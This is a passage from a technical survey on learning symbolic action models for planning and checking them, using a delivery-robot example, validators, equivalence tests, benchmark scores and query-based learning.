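A May 2026 workshop paper by Hudák and colleagues describes work in progress. In a test with pictures of handwritten digits, the actions raised the digit by one, lowered it by one or left it unchanged. Ten states would have been enough, but the team allowed 256 because learning was less stable with fewer. Only about ten of these states corresponded to clear digits, and the rest produced blurred or mixed images. The team warns that even a small chance of entering one of these meaningless states could ruin a formal analysis. On a pole-balancing task, the prototype could match a standard reinforcement learning method, but training was unstable and the network sometimes mapped everything to a few states. The team aims to guarantee that the learned model is probably approximately correct, but the paper does not yet prove any such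 guarantee.

### Which promise is worth having?

Exact recovery is an appealing guarantee because the learned model could then replace the true one for every purpose, including proving that a task is impossible. SIFT's theorem guarantees exact recovery once the traces are rich enough, but a user cannot check whether they are, and the theorem does not bound the model's error until then.

Soundness holds from the first trace, so a user does not have to judge whether there is enough data. This matters most when a failed action could cause damage. But a sound model may solve few problems, and it cannot be used to show that a task is impossible.

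The bound on missed problems makes soundness useful in practice because a user can calculate from it how many traces to collect. But the bound holds only if new problems come from the same source as the old ones, and a user cannot confirm from the traces that they do. SAM provides both soundness and the bound, at least for simple STRIPS domains. Passing a replay check does not establish either guarantee for a Python program.

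All these guarantees also depend on how well the symbols describe the world. So does the feasibility test for robot skills, which gives certainty only if the robot has an exact model of where each skill can start and end. The table shows what happens to the guarantees when an assumption is false.

| Assumption | How it could be false for the delivery robot | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| The predicates are correct and sufficient | The log has no column for free | Soundness. The planner may send a robot with a full gripper to pick up a package, and a log of successes gives no warning. |
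| The records contain no noise | The sensor misses the package during one successful pick | Soundness, because SAM drops a real precondition. Exact recovery can fail too, because SIFT may reject a true predicate. |
| The rules are fixed | The gripper sometimes slips, or wears out after training | Soundness. Intervals can cover occasional slips at a constant rate, but not a rate that rises later. |
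| New problems come from the same source | All packages in the traces started in lit cells, and now some start in dark ones | The bound on missed problems. Plans still work, but the planner may find none for many solvable problems. |

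## How can a learned model be checked?

A guarantee is only as good as its assumptions, and the traces alone seldom confirm those. To check a model, one has to compare it with something else, such as a plan, a stated property, another model, a log or the environment itself. Each comparison misses different mistakes. Consider two faulty versions of the delivery domain:

- In the *remote-drop model*, drop(o,c) lacks the precondition at(c), so the robot can put a package down in any cell from wherever it is.
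- In the *double-pick model*, pick(o,c) lacks the precondition free, so the robot can pick up a second package while holding the first.

### A plan against the model

Suppose the robot is in c1, package p is in c2, and the goal is atP(p,c3). A planner using the remote-drop model returns move(c1,c2), pick(p,c2), drop(p,c3). A plan validator checks each action's preconditions and applies its effects in turn, then checks the goal. The usual program for this is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). VAL accepts the plan if it is given the remote-drop model, but if it is given the true delivery domain, it rejects the third action because the robot is still in c2.

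A plan that passes validation is correct in the model the validator is given, but that model may be wrong. To test a learned model, researchers validate its plans against a model they trust. *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation* (Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang, 2025) did this with PDDL files that language models had written from descriptions. Forcing a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow PDDL's grammar on blocks problems eliminated its syntax errors, but 98% of its output still had semantic errors.

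A validator also gives a reason for each rejection, which a language model can use to revise its files. For a newer Qwen model of the same size, feedback from the planner and VAL roughly doubled the share of correct plans on the blocks problems. But three rounds of revision did about as well as generating four independent versions and counting the problem as solved if any worked.

### The model against stated properties

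A property check needs only the model and a statement of what should always or never happen. An *invariant* is a property that every reachable state should have, such as "the robot is in exactly one cell". One can prove this invariant by checking that each schema preserves it. In the true domain, `move` deletes one `at` fact and adds another, while `pick` and `drop` change no `at` facts. So if the robot starts in exactly one cell, it will always be in exactly one, on a grid of any size. If `move` did not delete `at(c)`, the proof would fail at that schema.

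Alternatively, a program can search for a forbidden state among those the model can reach. If the robot and two packages start in the same cell, the double-pick model needs only two actions to reach a state where the robot holds both packages. With one package, the search finds no forbidden state. Unlike the proof, a search covers only the problem it ran on, and an exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as problems grow.

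The remote-drop model would pass any check of this kind on a connected grid. The real robot can also reach every state the model reaches, although the model gets there by impossible steps. To catch the fault, someone would have to specify a property of steps, for example that a package can only arrive in a cell where the robot is.

Some learned rules imply invariants that nobody stated. In the sliding-tile puzzle, the preconditions that SYNTH learns for up() refer to the empty cell, so they work only if there is exactly one empty cell. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* points out that arguments determined in this way express invariants of the domain. A violation of such an invariant in a new state would show that the learned rule does not apply there.

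An exhaustive search that finds no forbidden state proves only that none is reachable in the model. The result also holds for the real robot if the model is complete, but a cautious model may leave out an action that would lead to a forbidden state. If the search does find a path to a forbidden state, the real robot is guaranteed to be able to follow it only if the model is sound.

### The model against a reference

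Researchers often generate traces from a known model, so they can compare the learned model with the original. The simplest comparison is textual. Precision is the share of the learned preconditions that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference preconditions that the learner found. The same scores exist for effects. Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, combine everything into one score per action:

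similarity = 1 − (|P Δ P′| + |E Δ E′|) / (|P ∪ P′| + |E ∪ E′|)

P and E are the preconditions and effects in the reference, P′ and E′ are those in the new model, and Δ gives the items that appear in only one of two sets. In the remote-drop model, drop has one of the reference's two preconditions and all three effects, so it scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The other two schemas score 1, so the average is 0.93. The double-pick model scores 0.94.

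Vyas and colleagues found that language models from 2024 or earlier often wrote actions that were close to the reference but not equivalent to it. They suggest using such models to write drafts that an expert then corrects. A textual score suits these drafts because it estimates how much editing they still need.

Differences in naming complicate the comparison. Xi and colleagues do not count swapped action names as errors. They also report an agreement score, which consistently fell as traces got longer, although accuracy in recognising states and actions sometimes rose. If a learner has invented its own predicates, there may be no text to compare them with.

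Equivalence tests compare what two models can do, regardless of how they are written. Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021) call two domains *functionally equivalent* if both can solve the same problems for any set of objects, even with different plans. Their program, D-VAL, first removes redundant actions. Suppose a delivery model also contains fetch(o,c,c'), which has the same effects as move(c,c') followed by pick(o,c'). D-VAL uses a planner to find this sequence and then deletes fetch. Next, it uses an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy logical constraints, to look for a one-to-one translation between the two models' predicates that makes the remaining actions match.

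D-VAL took less than 43 seconds on each of 75 tests based on 13 domains. If it finds a translation, the result holds for every planning problem, which no number of test runs could establish. But when two actions in a domain have the same effects, D-VAL cannot prove that two models differ, so it may return no result. It also needs both models to describe the world with the same number of facts, so it cannot check SIFT's model of the 8-puzzle, which has 26 predicates instead of 2.

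Being able to solve the same problems is also a weaker property than it sounds. On a connected grid, the remote-drop model has a plan for exactly the same delivery problems as the true domain, although its plans fail. The solvable problems differ only when some cells are cut off, because the remote-drop model still has plans for deliveries there. The definition covers all grids, so it distinguishes the two models, but a test that checked only whether a plan exists on connected grids would not.

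Other definitions compare individual steps or sequences. Reiter and colleagues require equivalent models to have the same successor states from every state. The remote-drop model violates this whenever the robot holds a package. Gösgens and colleagues compare whole action sequences. They call a sequence negative if an action needs a fact that an earlier action deleted and no action in between restored, and equivalent domains have the same negative sequences. The sequence move(c1,c2), pick(p,c2), drop(p,c1) is negative in the true domain because the move deletes at(c1), which the drop needs, but it is not negative in the remote-drop model.

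All these methods need a correct reference model. Someone who learns a model because nobody has written one cannot use them.

### Scoring predictions and plans

In *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (2025), Stern, Lamanna and colleagues argue for measuring how useful a model is, rather than its textual similarity to a reference model. Aineto, Jiménez Celorrio and Onaindia had already scored models against observed executions, as well as by textual similarity, in *Learning action models with minimal observability* (the FAMA paper). But this was not the norm. Of the nine learning algorithms that Stern and colleagues list, the papers on six reported textual similarity, and the papers on only three reported how many problems the models could solve.

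*Predictive scores* compare the model's predictions with the results of trying actions in a set of test states. For applicability, precision is the share of the model's allowed actions that are actually possible, and recall is the share of possible actions that the model allows. Similar scores compare predicted changes with real ones. *Problem-solving scores* come from running a planner with the learned model. The solving ratio is the share of problems for which the planner finds a plan that works, and the false-plan ratio is the share for which it finds a plan that fails.

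The two faulty delivery models show how these scores can differ. The test problems use a row of three cells and cover every combination of starting cells for the robot and the packages, with each package going to any cell other than its starting one. That gives 18 problems with one package and 108 with two. The table's results are for a planner that returns a shortest plan, and the textual and applicability scores are averages over the three schemas.

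| Measure | Remote-drop model | Double-pick model |
|---|---|---|
| Textual similarity | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Applicability precision, one package | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Applicability precision, two packages | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Failed plans, one package | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Failed plans, two packages | 108 of 108 | at least 42 of 108 |

In the remote-drop model, the robot can drop its last package from where it picked it up, so every shortest plan ends with a drop from a distance and fails. With one package, the double-pick model makes no mistakes. With two, the robot carries both at once whenever they have to cross the same boundary in the same direction, which happens in 42 problems. In the other 66, some shortest plans work and others may not, so the result depends on which one the planner chooses. The textual scores do not reflect any of these differences.

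Stern and colleagues found equally large discrepancies in a benchmark of 20 standard domains. Each learner received ten traces per domain, in which an agent followed correct plans but took a random action 20% of the time. The predictive scores came from 100 more such traces, and the problem-solving scores came from up to ten problems per domain. The table includes SAM, the sound learner from the previous section, and OffLAM, which is designed for incomplete records.

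| Domain and learner | Textual precision and recall (preconditions) | Applicability precision and recall | Problems solved | False plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack, OffLAM | 0.97, 0.86 | 0.92, 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| Goldminer, OffLAM | 0.80, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| Goldminer, SAM | 0.39, 0.98 | 1.00, 0.98 | 100% | 0% |
| Nomystery, SAM | 0.66, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.67 | 0% | 0% |

In Childsnack, OffLAM missed one precondition because it does not support rules that name a fixed object, and every plan failed. SAM's Goldminer model differs much more from the reference, which lacks most of the model's preconditions, but it solved every problem. Extra preconditions do no harm if they are always true when the action is useful. In Nomystery they evidently did harm, because SAM's model produced no working plans, although it produced no false ones either.

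OffLAM's Goldminer model scored 1.00 on every measure of how well it predicted actions' applicability and effects, yet all its plans failed. One action deletes a fact, but that fact was already false whenever the action occurred in the training traces, so OffLAM never learned the deletion. SAM didn't learn it either, but its model required the fact to be false before the action, so its plans avoided the problem.

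The test states missed the error because they came from an agent that planned with the true model. Stern and colleagues point out that a planner using a faulty model behaves differently. If an error makes the goal look easier to reach, the planner will head for the states where the model is wrong. A low error rate on ordinary states therefore doesn't reliably predict how often plans will fail.

Problem-solving scores avoid this weakness but depend on the planner, the time limit and the choice of problems. For example, the double-pick model would get a perfect score on a test set with only one package. The scores also don't distinguish an overly strict model from one that is merely hard to plan with, unless failures are broken down by type. The benchmark's software, AMLGym, separately counts time-outs, syntax errors and problems that the planner declares unsolvable, according to its *Problem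 solving* page. By 2026 AMLGym also covered learners that choose their own actions, such as OLAM.

In principle, one can compute both kinds of score without a written reference model, by trying the actions and plans in the environment. But AMLGym's tests use a reference model as the environment, so they do not show how well the learners perform in a world that no STRIPS model describes exactly.

### The model against records

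When there is no reference model and trying actions takes a lot of resources, a log may be the only evidence available for checking a learned model. Rodionov notes that replaying the log tests only whether the model is consistent with that finite history.

The usefulness of replay depends on what the log contains. Both faulty delivery models pass a replay of any log of successful actions, however long, because a missing precondition never rules out an action that succeeded. Only a failed attempt to drop a package in another cell would reveal the fault in the remote-drop model. Replay is much better at detecting wrong effects and overly strict preconditions, because every successful action tests for them.

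A program could also pass by storing a special case for each recorded step, but then it would predict nothing new. Rodionov warns that comparing screens exactly can cause a milder version of this problem. The comparison can help an agent notice clues it has overlooked, but it can also lead the agent to fit incidental visual details.

Held-out transitions, which the learner has never seen, are a better test because memorising does not help. A model with error rate ε on some source of transitions has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ of correctly predicting n transitions drawn at random from that source. For ε = 1% and n = 299, this is just under 5%, so a perfect score on 299 transitions is fairly strong evidence that the error rate is below 1%. This applies only to transitions from the same source, and a planner may choose quite different ones, as the Goldminer model shows.

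### Choosing questions that separate the hypotheses

A tester can ask for informative data instead of waiting for it. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) presents a method for learning the model of an agent whose internal workings are hidden. The agent must be connected to a simulator. The user supplies predicates and defines how to determine whether each is true in a simulator state, and the agent supplies the names and parameters of its actions.

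Each query consists of a starting state and a plan. The answer is the number of steps the agent could carry out and the state it ended in. For example, the starting state might have the robot in c2 with package p in its gripper, and the plan might be drop(p,c3). If the agent cannot carry out this plan, the remote-drop model is wrong.

There are far too many possible models to test one by one. As in the previous section, each of the 17 possible facts in the delivery schemas has three options as a precondition and three as an effect. Two of these nine combinations are redundant, which leaves seven per fact and 7¹⁷, or about 230 trillion, possible models.

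The algorithm therefore starts with an empty model and settles one detail at a time:

1. It picks a fact, an action and a role, such as at(c) as a precondition of drop, and creates three versions of the partial model. The fact is positive in one, negative in another and absent from the third.
2. For a pair of versions, it builds a planning problem in which both run side by side. The goal is a situation where their states differ or only one of them can carry out the next action. A planner's solution is the query.
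3. It puts the query to the agent and discards any version that the answer contradicts. This also removes every complete model that extends the discarded version.
4. If the agent cannot carry out the plan because of a precondition the algorithm has not considered yet, the algorithm looks for a state where the failed action does work. It then tests which facts the action needs.

Verma and colleagues prove that this procedure ends and that every remaining model is functionally equivalent to the agent's. In tests on ten standard domains, the procedure needed 17 queries for Gripper, 48 for the blocks domain, 68 for Logistics and 535 for the card game Freecell. Using a separate query to settle each detail of Freecell would have taken 2,000 queries. Most queries took a few milliseconds to generate, but those for Freecell took over two seconds each.

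FAMA, which received random traces of three actions, sometimes came close to the true model sooner. But its accuracy rose and fell with more traces, so there was no obvious point to stop. The query method shows how many details are still unresolved, which is a considerable practical advantage over SIFT, whose users cannot tell whether they have enough traces. The comparison with FAMA again favours the query method because it could choose its data.

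The method also worked for two simulators that report states as images, with an average of 201 queries for Sokoban and 252 for a game with locked doors. For both, the team wrote a classifier for each predicate by hand. The proof assumes that the agent's model fits the STRIPS format and that the user's predicates can express it. Since the answers to the queries come from the simulator, any mistake in it will also appear in the result. The check compares the model with a simulation of the world, which may be the only safe option for a robot that could break something.

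*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) extended the approach to agents whose basic actions mean little to a user, such as keystrokes in a video game. The algorithm translates recorded states into the user's vocabulary and treats each change in the description as a possible capability, such as defeating a monster. It then queries the agent to find out whether it can get from one state to another by any means. In tests on four games, agents with a fixed policy usually needed more queries than agents that searched for a solution, because many of the proposed routes did not fit the policy.

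### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The agent's last chance to check a model is while using it. As in the repair loop described earlier, the agent compares each result with the model's prediction and drops the rest of the plan at the first mismatch. Rodionov's verification agent has a program for this, but none of the prompts mentions it, so the study does not measure how much it helps.

With the remote-drop model, the delivery robot would stop at the third action, in c2 with the package still in its gripper. It would then have a record of a failed attempt, which replaying successes cannot provide. Stopping prevents later errors from building on the first, but it cannot undo damage already done. When the prediction matches what the robot observes, this shows only that the model correctly predicted the visible results of one step. If the robot cannot see its gripper, it may not notice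 that a package has slipped out until it tries to put the package down.

### Can people read learned models?

A person who understands a model can use knowledge that no log or test set contains. But learned models are often hard to read even when they are correct. Invented predicate names, such as SIFT's f1, are one reason. In STRIPS+, the precondition of up() in the sliding-tile puzzle is

blank(z₁) ∧ above(z₁,z₂) ∧ at(z₃,z₂).

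If the same rule read f7(z₁) ∧ f12(z₁,z₂) ∧ f3(z₃,z₂), a reader couldn't interpret it without a key to the predicates. The reader can partly reconstruct that key by checking which actions change each predicate. If only move changes f1, making it true for the cell the robot enters and false for the cell it leaves, then f1 probably means "the robot is here". For a model with dozens of overlapping predicates, this takes substantial work.

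A learned model is also harder to check when it has many conditions. For the tpp domain in Stern and colleagues' benchmark, SAM's preconditions have a textual precision of 0.29, so on average about seven in ten do not appear in the human-written model. A reader cannot tell from the text which ones matter. Rules for conditional effects can be even longer, because they may combine "or" with statements about all objects of some kind.

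Programs usually have sensibly named variables, and a loop can replace a long list of conditions. But a world model in Python can run to hundreds of lines, and a change in one function may affect another far away. For an exact replay check, Rodionov's programs must also reconstruct starting states and draw the screen, so the reader has to separate the rules of the game from the code that draws it.

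In the 2021 paper, Verma and colleagues tested whether people can use learned descriptions. They recruited 108 people online and explained the rules of a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*. One group read descriptions of the keystrokes, and the other read descriptions of six learned capabilities. Each of five questions showed two pictures of the game and asked which sequence of keystrokes or capabilities would lead from one to the other. After screening, 41 people remained in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. The capability group answered more questions correctly and was significantly faster on all five.

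This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had chosen predicates with plain English meanings, such as "alive" and "next to", and templates turned the rules into sentences. Each capability also does more than a single keystroke, so part of the advantage may come from having fewer steps to think through. Most importantly, the participants used the descriptions to predict behaviour and did not have to look for mistakes in them. A missing condition is easy to overlook because the rest of the rule can sound sensible. For example, the faulty rule in the remote-drop model reads in English as "if the robot is holding a package, it can put the package down in a cell".

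## How do learned models fare under conditions they have not seen?

Most of the checks in the last section test a model in situations like those it learned from. A delivery robot may face different ones. It may have to handle more packages or work in a larger building, or a task may require an action that nobody has tried. A software update may change what its gripper can do. The packages may arrive in a wrapping that its camera has never recorded, and the robot can then fail even if every rule in its model is correct.

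### More objects and longer tasks

Lifted rules carry over to larger problems because each rule involves only a few objects. The schema for pick(o,c) refers to one package, one cell and the gripper, so adding a hundred packages changes nothing the rule depends on. In *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026), an agent learned the rules of a game in which it must reach a goal without stepping into lava. It learned on a 10-by-10 grid, and its model then worked on a larger grid without further training. This was partly because the researchers specified which cells are next to each other, so the agent did not have to learn it.

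A rule learned from a small problem can look general but hold only because of a coincidence in that problem. If there is only one package and it is on the floor, the gripper must be empty. A learner that prefers short rules can therefore omit the precondition `free` from `pick` without ever making a wrong prediction on that problem. This produces the double-pick model from the last section.

A cautious learner keeps free as a precondition of move, but it can also keep preconditions that move doesn't need. If every doorway in the training building works in both directions, adjacent(c',c) is true whenever the robot moves from c to c', so the learner keeps it too. In a larger building with a one-way door, its planner will never use that door. The learner would drop this precondition after one trip through a one-way door, but not after thousands more trips through two-way doors. SYNTH's invalid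 descriptions on boards smaller than 5 by 5 were a mistake of the same kind.

Lifting also depends on sorting objects into the right types. In an example from Courtis and colleagues, a learner puts movable blocks and fixed walls into one type, so a single rule for position covers both and the same push seems to have different results. Splitting the type fixes this. But a missing condition produces the same mixed results, so their system, OPINE-World, has to test both explanations before it changes the model.

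Model errors are more likely to disrupt longer tasks. In the test described earlier, OPINE-World's programs predicted 83.9% of unseen transitions exactly. If errors were independent, a ten-step plan would go exactly as predicted only 17% of the time (0.839¹⁰). Plans can succeed more often than that because many errors concern details that don't affect the goal. They can also succeed less often if the planner favors plans that rely on the model's errors, as it did in Goldminer.

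### Actions that nobody has tried

Suppose the delivery robot's log contains 1,000 drops, all in cells with no other package. Two models fit this log perfectly. Model A is the ordinary delivery domain. Model B adds a precondition to drop that the cell contain no other package, perhaps because the gripper needs room to open.

| Attempt | Times in the log | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
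| Drop a package in an empty cell | 1,000 | success | success |
| Drop a package next to another one | 0 | success | failure |

Now the goal is to have both p and q in c3. A planner using model A puts p in c3, fetches q and drops it there too. With model B, the planner reports that the task is impossible. Another 1,000 drops into empty cells would not help to decide between them. By Bayes' rule,

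P(A | log) / P(B | log) = [P(log | A) / P(log | B)] · [P(A) / P(B)].

Both models predict every recorded outcome with certainty, so the first ratio on the right is 1 however long the log gets, and the learner keeps its initial preference between them. A sound learner has to act as if B were true, while a learner that favours short rules chooses A. A language model's choice will probably depend on the text about packages it was trained on.

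To distinguish A from B, the robot leaves p in c3, brings q and tries to drop it. If actions have fixed outcomes, success rules out B and failure rules out A. The query method of Verma and colleagues automates the search for such experiments.

OPINE-World reports a case in which a program passed its replay checks on a game's earlier levels with a wrong rule. A gate moved when something stepped onto a plate, and the program's rule was that the gate then stayed where it was permanently. An alternative rule, that every new press moves the gate back or forth, fitted levels 2 and 3 equally well, because nothing there had pressed the plate twice without a reset in between. A double press on level 5 showed that the alternative rule was correct.

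Whether an agent finds such experiments depends on how it explores. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and language models do this. In its protocol, WorldTest, an agent first explores an environment without any goal or reward, for as long as it likes, and can return to the starting state at any time. It knows what type of question will follow but not the details. It then faces a task in a version of the same environment and is scored only on its behaviour, so neither people nor programs have to write down what they have learned.

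AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of growing plants and the strategy game Nim. Each has three tasks:

- *Prediction.* The agent watches a recording with parts hidden and chooses which of six pictures completes the last frame.
- *Change detection.* One rule changes while the agent is acting, and the agent has to identify the moment when it happened.
- *Planning.* The agent has to produce a given arrangement of objects and can no longer reset.

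The human baseline was 90.2%, while OpenAI's o3, the best of the first five models, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, which the team tested later, scored 39.9%. It reached 55.8% in planning, 44.2% in prediction and 19.8% in change detection. Opus 4.6 is much older than the models that came close to 100% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, so these scores do not show how large the gap between models and humans is now.

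The human baseline is also generous. The team recruited 517 people and collected 20 attempts at each problem. They used the 80th-percentile score to represent an engaged person, so a problem that only a quarter of the participants solved counts as solved. The language models had one attempt each.

A low score does not prove that an agent has the wrong model, either, because the agent may use a correct model poorly. The team built another agent that had the true program of every environment, and it still did worse than people on all three tasks. It searched at most ten steps ahead when planning, and looked for rule changes by acting at random.

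While exploring, people triggered an average of 92.5% of an environment's rules at least once, compared with 69% to 83% for the first five language models. An agent can only guess at rules it has never triggered. For four of the five models, scores tended to be higher when the model had triggered more of the rules (correlations of 0.31 to 0.40). The fifth showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant.

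People also used resets more than the models did. After a reset, they tended to repeat much of what they had just done, with an average overlap of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Repeating a sequence with one change is how one would tell model A from model B. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 environments. Warrier and colleagues caution that they have not shown that resets cause the better scores.

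There is much less evidence of this kind for robots. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 160 benchmarks for robots, embodied agents and world models. Hardly any measure whether a system can predict what would have happened if it had acted differently, and only four turn a model's predictions into actions and score the result.

### When the rules change

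The first five language models tested on AutumnBench also often kept basing their predictions on the rules they had learned, even when they detected that new observations contradicted those rules.

Symbolic learners can get stuck in a similar way, for a different reason. Suppose that after a software update the robot can pick up packages only in lit cells. The old log contains successful picks in dark cells, so SAM, the cautious learner, has removed lit(c) from the preconditions and does not add it back. If a new log contains a failed pick in a dark cell, no STRIPS model fits both logs. The learner has to discard the old successes in dark cells before it can restore lit(c).

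Ideally, the repair then leaves the rest of the model alone. Courtis and colleagues measured how much of a program had to change in one ARC-AGI-3 game, g50t, after three kinds of change:

- *A changed mechanic.* They rotated by 90 degrees the rule that determines which way a sliding door moves.
- *New objects and relations.* These came from the game itself, which introduces them at later levels.
- *A changed global rule.* A timer counted down on every third move instead of every second.

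The experiment compared three ways of organising the program. The full system could arrange its rules freely, guided by its table of counted effects. A *monolithic* program had to put all transitions into one function, and a *type-bound* program had to attach every rule to a type of object. For the changed doors and the changed timer, the language model received 250 recorded actions from the altered game and repaired ten programs of each kind. The table shows averages.

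| Change | Program | Lines changed | Share of program rewritten (%) | Rounds of repair | Output tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Full system | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 26 |
| Doors | Monolithic | 314 | 46 | 5.0 | 77 |
| Doors | Type-bound | 230 | 28 | 5.0 | 72 |
| New objects | Full system | 108 | 26 | 4.7 | 102 |
| New objects | Monolithic | 116 | 31 | 3.9 | 85 |
| New objects | Type-bound | 146 | 34 | 5.1 | 118 |
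| Timer | Full system | 100 | 16 | 4.0 | 40 |
| Timer | Monolithic | 164 | 24 | 4.0 | 57 |
| Timer | Type-bound | 145 | 17 | 4.0 | 56 |

With the doors, the full system usually had to correct about five lines in one place, while the other programs needed extensive rewriting. The difference in lines is statistically significant (p = 0.002, the strongest result a comparison of ten pairs can give). Although the change affected only one type of object, some type-bound programs had committed early to the wrong types, which was hard to undo. Many effects in this game also involve several objects at once and don't belong to any one type.

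The advantage mostly disappeared with new objects, because a new level usually affected several existing rules. In that case, the monolithic programs needed fewer tokens than the full system. For the timer, the full system used fewer tokens but no fewer rounds of repair, and the differences in the number of changed lines could be due to chance.

Courtis and colleagues report that the full system's predictions for unseen transitions in the altered game improved after the door repair, but their accuracy figures are for programs learned from the unaltered game. On the same 100,000 unseen transitions as before, the full system predicted 83.9% exactly, compared with 73.2% for monolithic programs, 71.6% for programs written without the table of counts, and 64.4% for type-bound programs. The standard deviation within a group was 9 to 24 points, so the ranking is uncertain.

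These tests cover one game and one language model. They also start after the agent has collected evidence of the change, so they do not measure how long the agent would take to notice it. A STRIPS model has some of the full system's advantage by design, because each action has its own schema. If only the rule for picking up packages changes, only the pick schema needs editing.

### When things look different

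In the tests so far, the learner knew what state it was in. AutumnBench gives language models the grid as text, and the test on 100,000 transitions supplied the true objects before each step. A robot has to work out the state from its cameras, and if it makes a mistake, a plan that would work in the state it inferred can fail in the real one.

Suppose the robot is in c2, holding package p, which has shiny wrapping. The classifier learned from cardboard boxes and fails to recognise the package in the gripper. It outputs at(c2), atP(p,c2) and free instead of at(c2) and hold(p). If the goal is to have p in c3, the planner returns pick(p,c2), move(c2,c3), drop(p,c3). The planner's rules are all correct, but the first action makes the robot reach for the floor while it is already holding the package.

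Small error rates on individual facts add up. The Gripper domain in the earlier image experiments had 28 facts. If a classifier is right about each one 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole state right only 57% of the time, so 98% accuracy per fact can be too low. This calculation does not predict how many plans will fail, because real errors tend to occur together and many facts don't matter for a given task.

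The robot experiments described earlier suggest that wrong predicate labels are a common cause of failure in new scenes. They caused all five of pix2pred's failures in 30 trials with new objects, rooms or goals, and classifier errors in unfamiliar situations caused most of UniPred's failures on a real arm. Counting failed plans does not measure how often a classifier is wrong about a particular predicate, because some wrong labels do no harm and a planner may never use others.

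Grounding errors also make repairs riskier. If the robot picks up the package and the classifier still reports free, the prediction and the observation disagree, just as they would if the gripper had broken. A learner that responds by changing the rule will damage a correct model. To reduce this risk, the robot can look again from another angle before the learner changes anything. If the reading changes although nobody has acted, the classifier has made an error. Invariants can also catch impossible readings, such as one that puts the robot in two cells at once, but they would not catch the error in this example because the reading describes a possible state.

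### Detecting and repairing a faulty rule

After every step, the lava-game agent of Crespo-Fernández and colleagues compares the state it predicted with what happened and repairs its model. It adds rules to explain changes it did not predict, and deletes rules that predicted changes that did not happen. Like STRIPS, it assumes that nothing changes except what its rules predict.

New rules come from templates, such as

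P(X,Y) ← Q(X,Z), R(Z,Y).

If Q is "robot X is in cell Z" and R is "cell Z is next to cell Y", this template defines a new predicate P, meaning "robot X is next to cell Y". The agent stores the predicates it invents and reuses them. In the lava game, its rules for changing position and for dying both used an invented predicate that roughly means "moving".

The model grew whenever something unexpected happened and shrank when predictions failed. By step 23 it had settled at 43 rules, of which 28 defined invented predicates, 13 described what actions add and 2 described what they remove. The agent reached the goal in its second episode, after one failure. PPO, a standard neural reinforcement learning method, first succeeded in episode 129 and did not succeed reliably until around episode 300. The comparison favours the symbolic agent because people gave it the basic predicates, their types and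 the templates, while PPO had to learn from images. PPO did, however, start with a pretrained image network.

In principle, the same procedure could handle a changed rule, since the agent deletes a rule when its prediction fails and uses the new outcome to form a replacement. But the experiment shows this repair only while the agent was first learning a game whose rules stayed fixed. The procedure also assumes that the agent sees every fact correctly. A single misread image could make the agent delete a correct rule, much as one missed package makes SAM drop a real precondition.

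Comparing predictions with outcomes is also much better at revealing new abilities than lost ones. If the updated robot does something the old model rules out, one recorded instance shows that the model is wrong. But if the robot can no longer pick up packages in dark cells, the loss will not appear in a log of successful picks, for the same reason that replaying successes cannot reveal a missing precondition.

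*Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) addresses this problem for an agent that has changed since it was last modelled. Its algorithm, DAAISy, needs the old model, a few recent observations and a simulator of the changed agent. It also assumes that the agent always takes the shortest plan to its goal, so a plan longer than the old model predicts is evidence that the agent has changed.

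Suppose the delivery robot used to drive through a dark cell in two moves, and now takes four moves to go around it. The old model still produces the two-move plan. The robot would take the shorter route if it could, so an action in the old plan must no longer work as before. DAAISy finds the first action at which the old and new routes differ, here the move into the dark cell, and marks every precondition and effect in that action's schema as doubtful. It then uses queries to resolve these doubts. For example, it can take a state in which the move worked, switch off the light in the target cell, and query the result of the same move.

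Nayyar and colleagues tested DAAISy on six standard domains. They used the standard version of each domain as the changed agent, altered it at random to produce "old" models, and gave DAAISy one recorded plan of ten actions. The table shows how many queries DAAISy needed when half of the model's details had changed, and how many the method of Verma and colleagues needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

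| Domain | Details in the model | Queries from scratch | Queries with DAAISy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Miconic | 36 | 32 | 7.7 |
| Satellite | 50 | 34 | 9 |
| Blocks | 52 | 40 | 11.4 |
| Termes | 134 | 115 | 27 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316 | 61 |

DAAISy saves queries by asking only about details that the observations have made doubtful, so it can miss changes. If ten observed actions never involve a changed rule, the model keeps the old version. In Gripper and the blocks domain, the repaired models were nearly correct when up to 40% of the details had changed. When more than half had changed, accuracy was still at least 70% in five of the six domains, and when everything had changed, it was at least 50% in all six. Learning from scratch takes more queries but always produced a fully correct model in these tests. Nayyar and colleagues do not establish how much change makes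 starting from scratch worthwhile, and in practice a user would not know in advance how much has changed.

The simulator is a further limitation. After a software update, a company can query the new software by running it in the simulator. But if the gripper has worn out, the simulator will still simulate a good one, so its results will still match the old model.

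## Could a safety guarantee rest on a learned model?

The mismatch between a worn gripper and its simulator would matter more if the company had also used the simulator's rules to prove that the robot is safe. Even so, some researchers want safety proofs for advanced AI systems to rest on models of the world, and they expect machines will have to learn many of them.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

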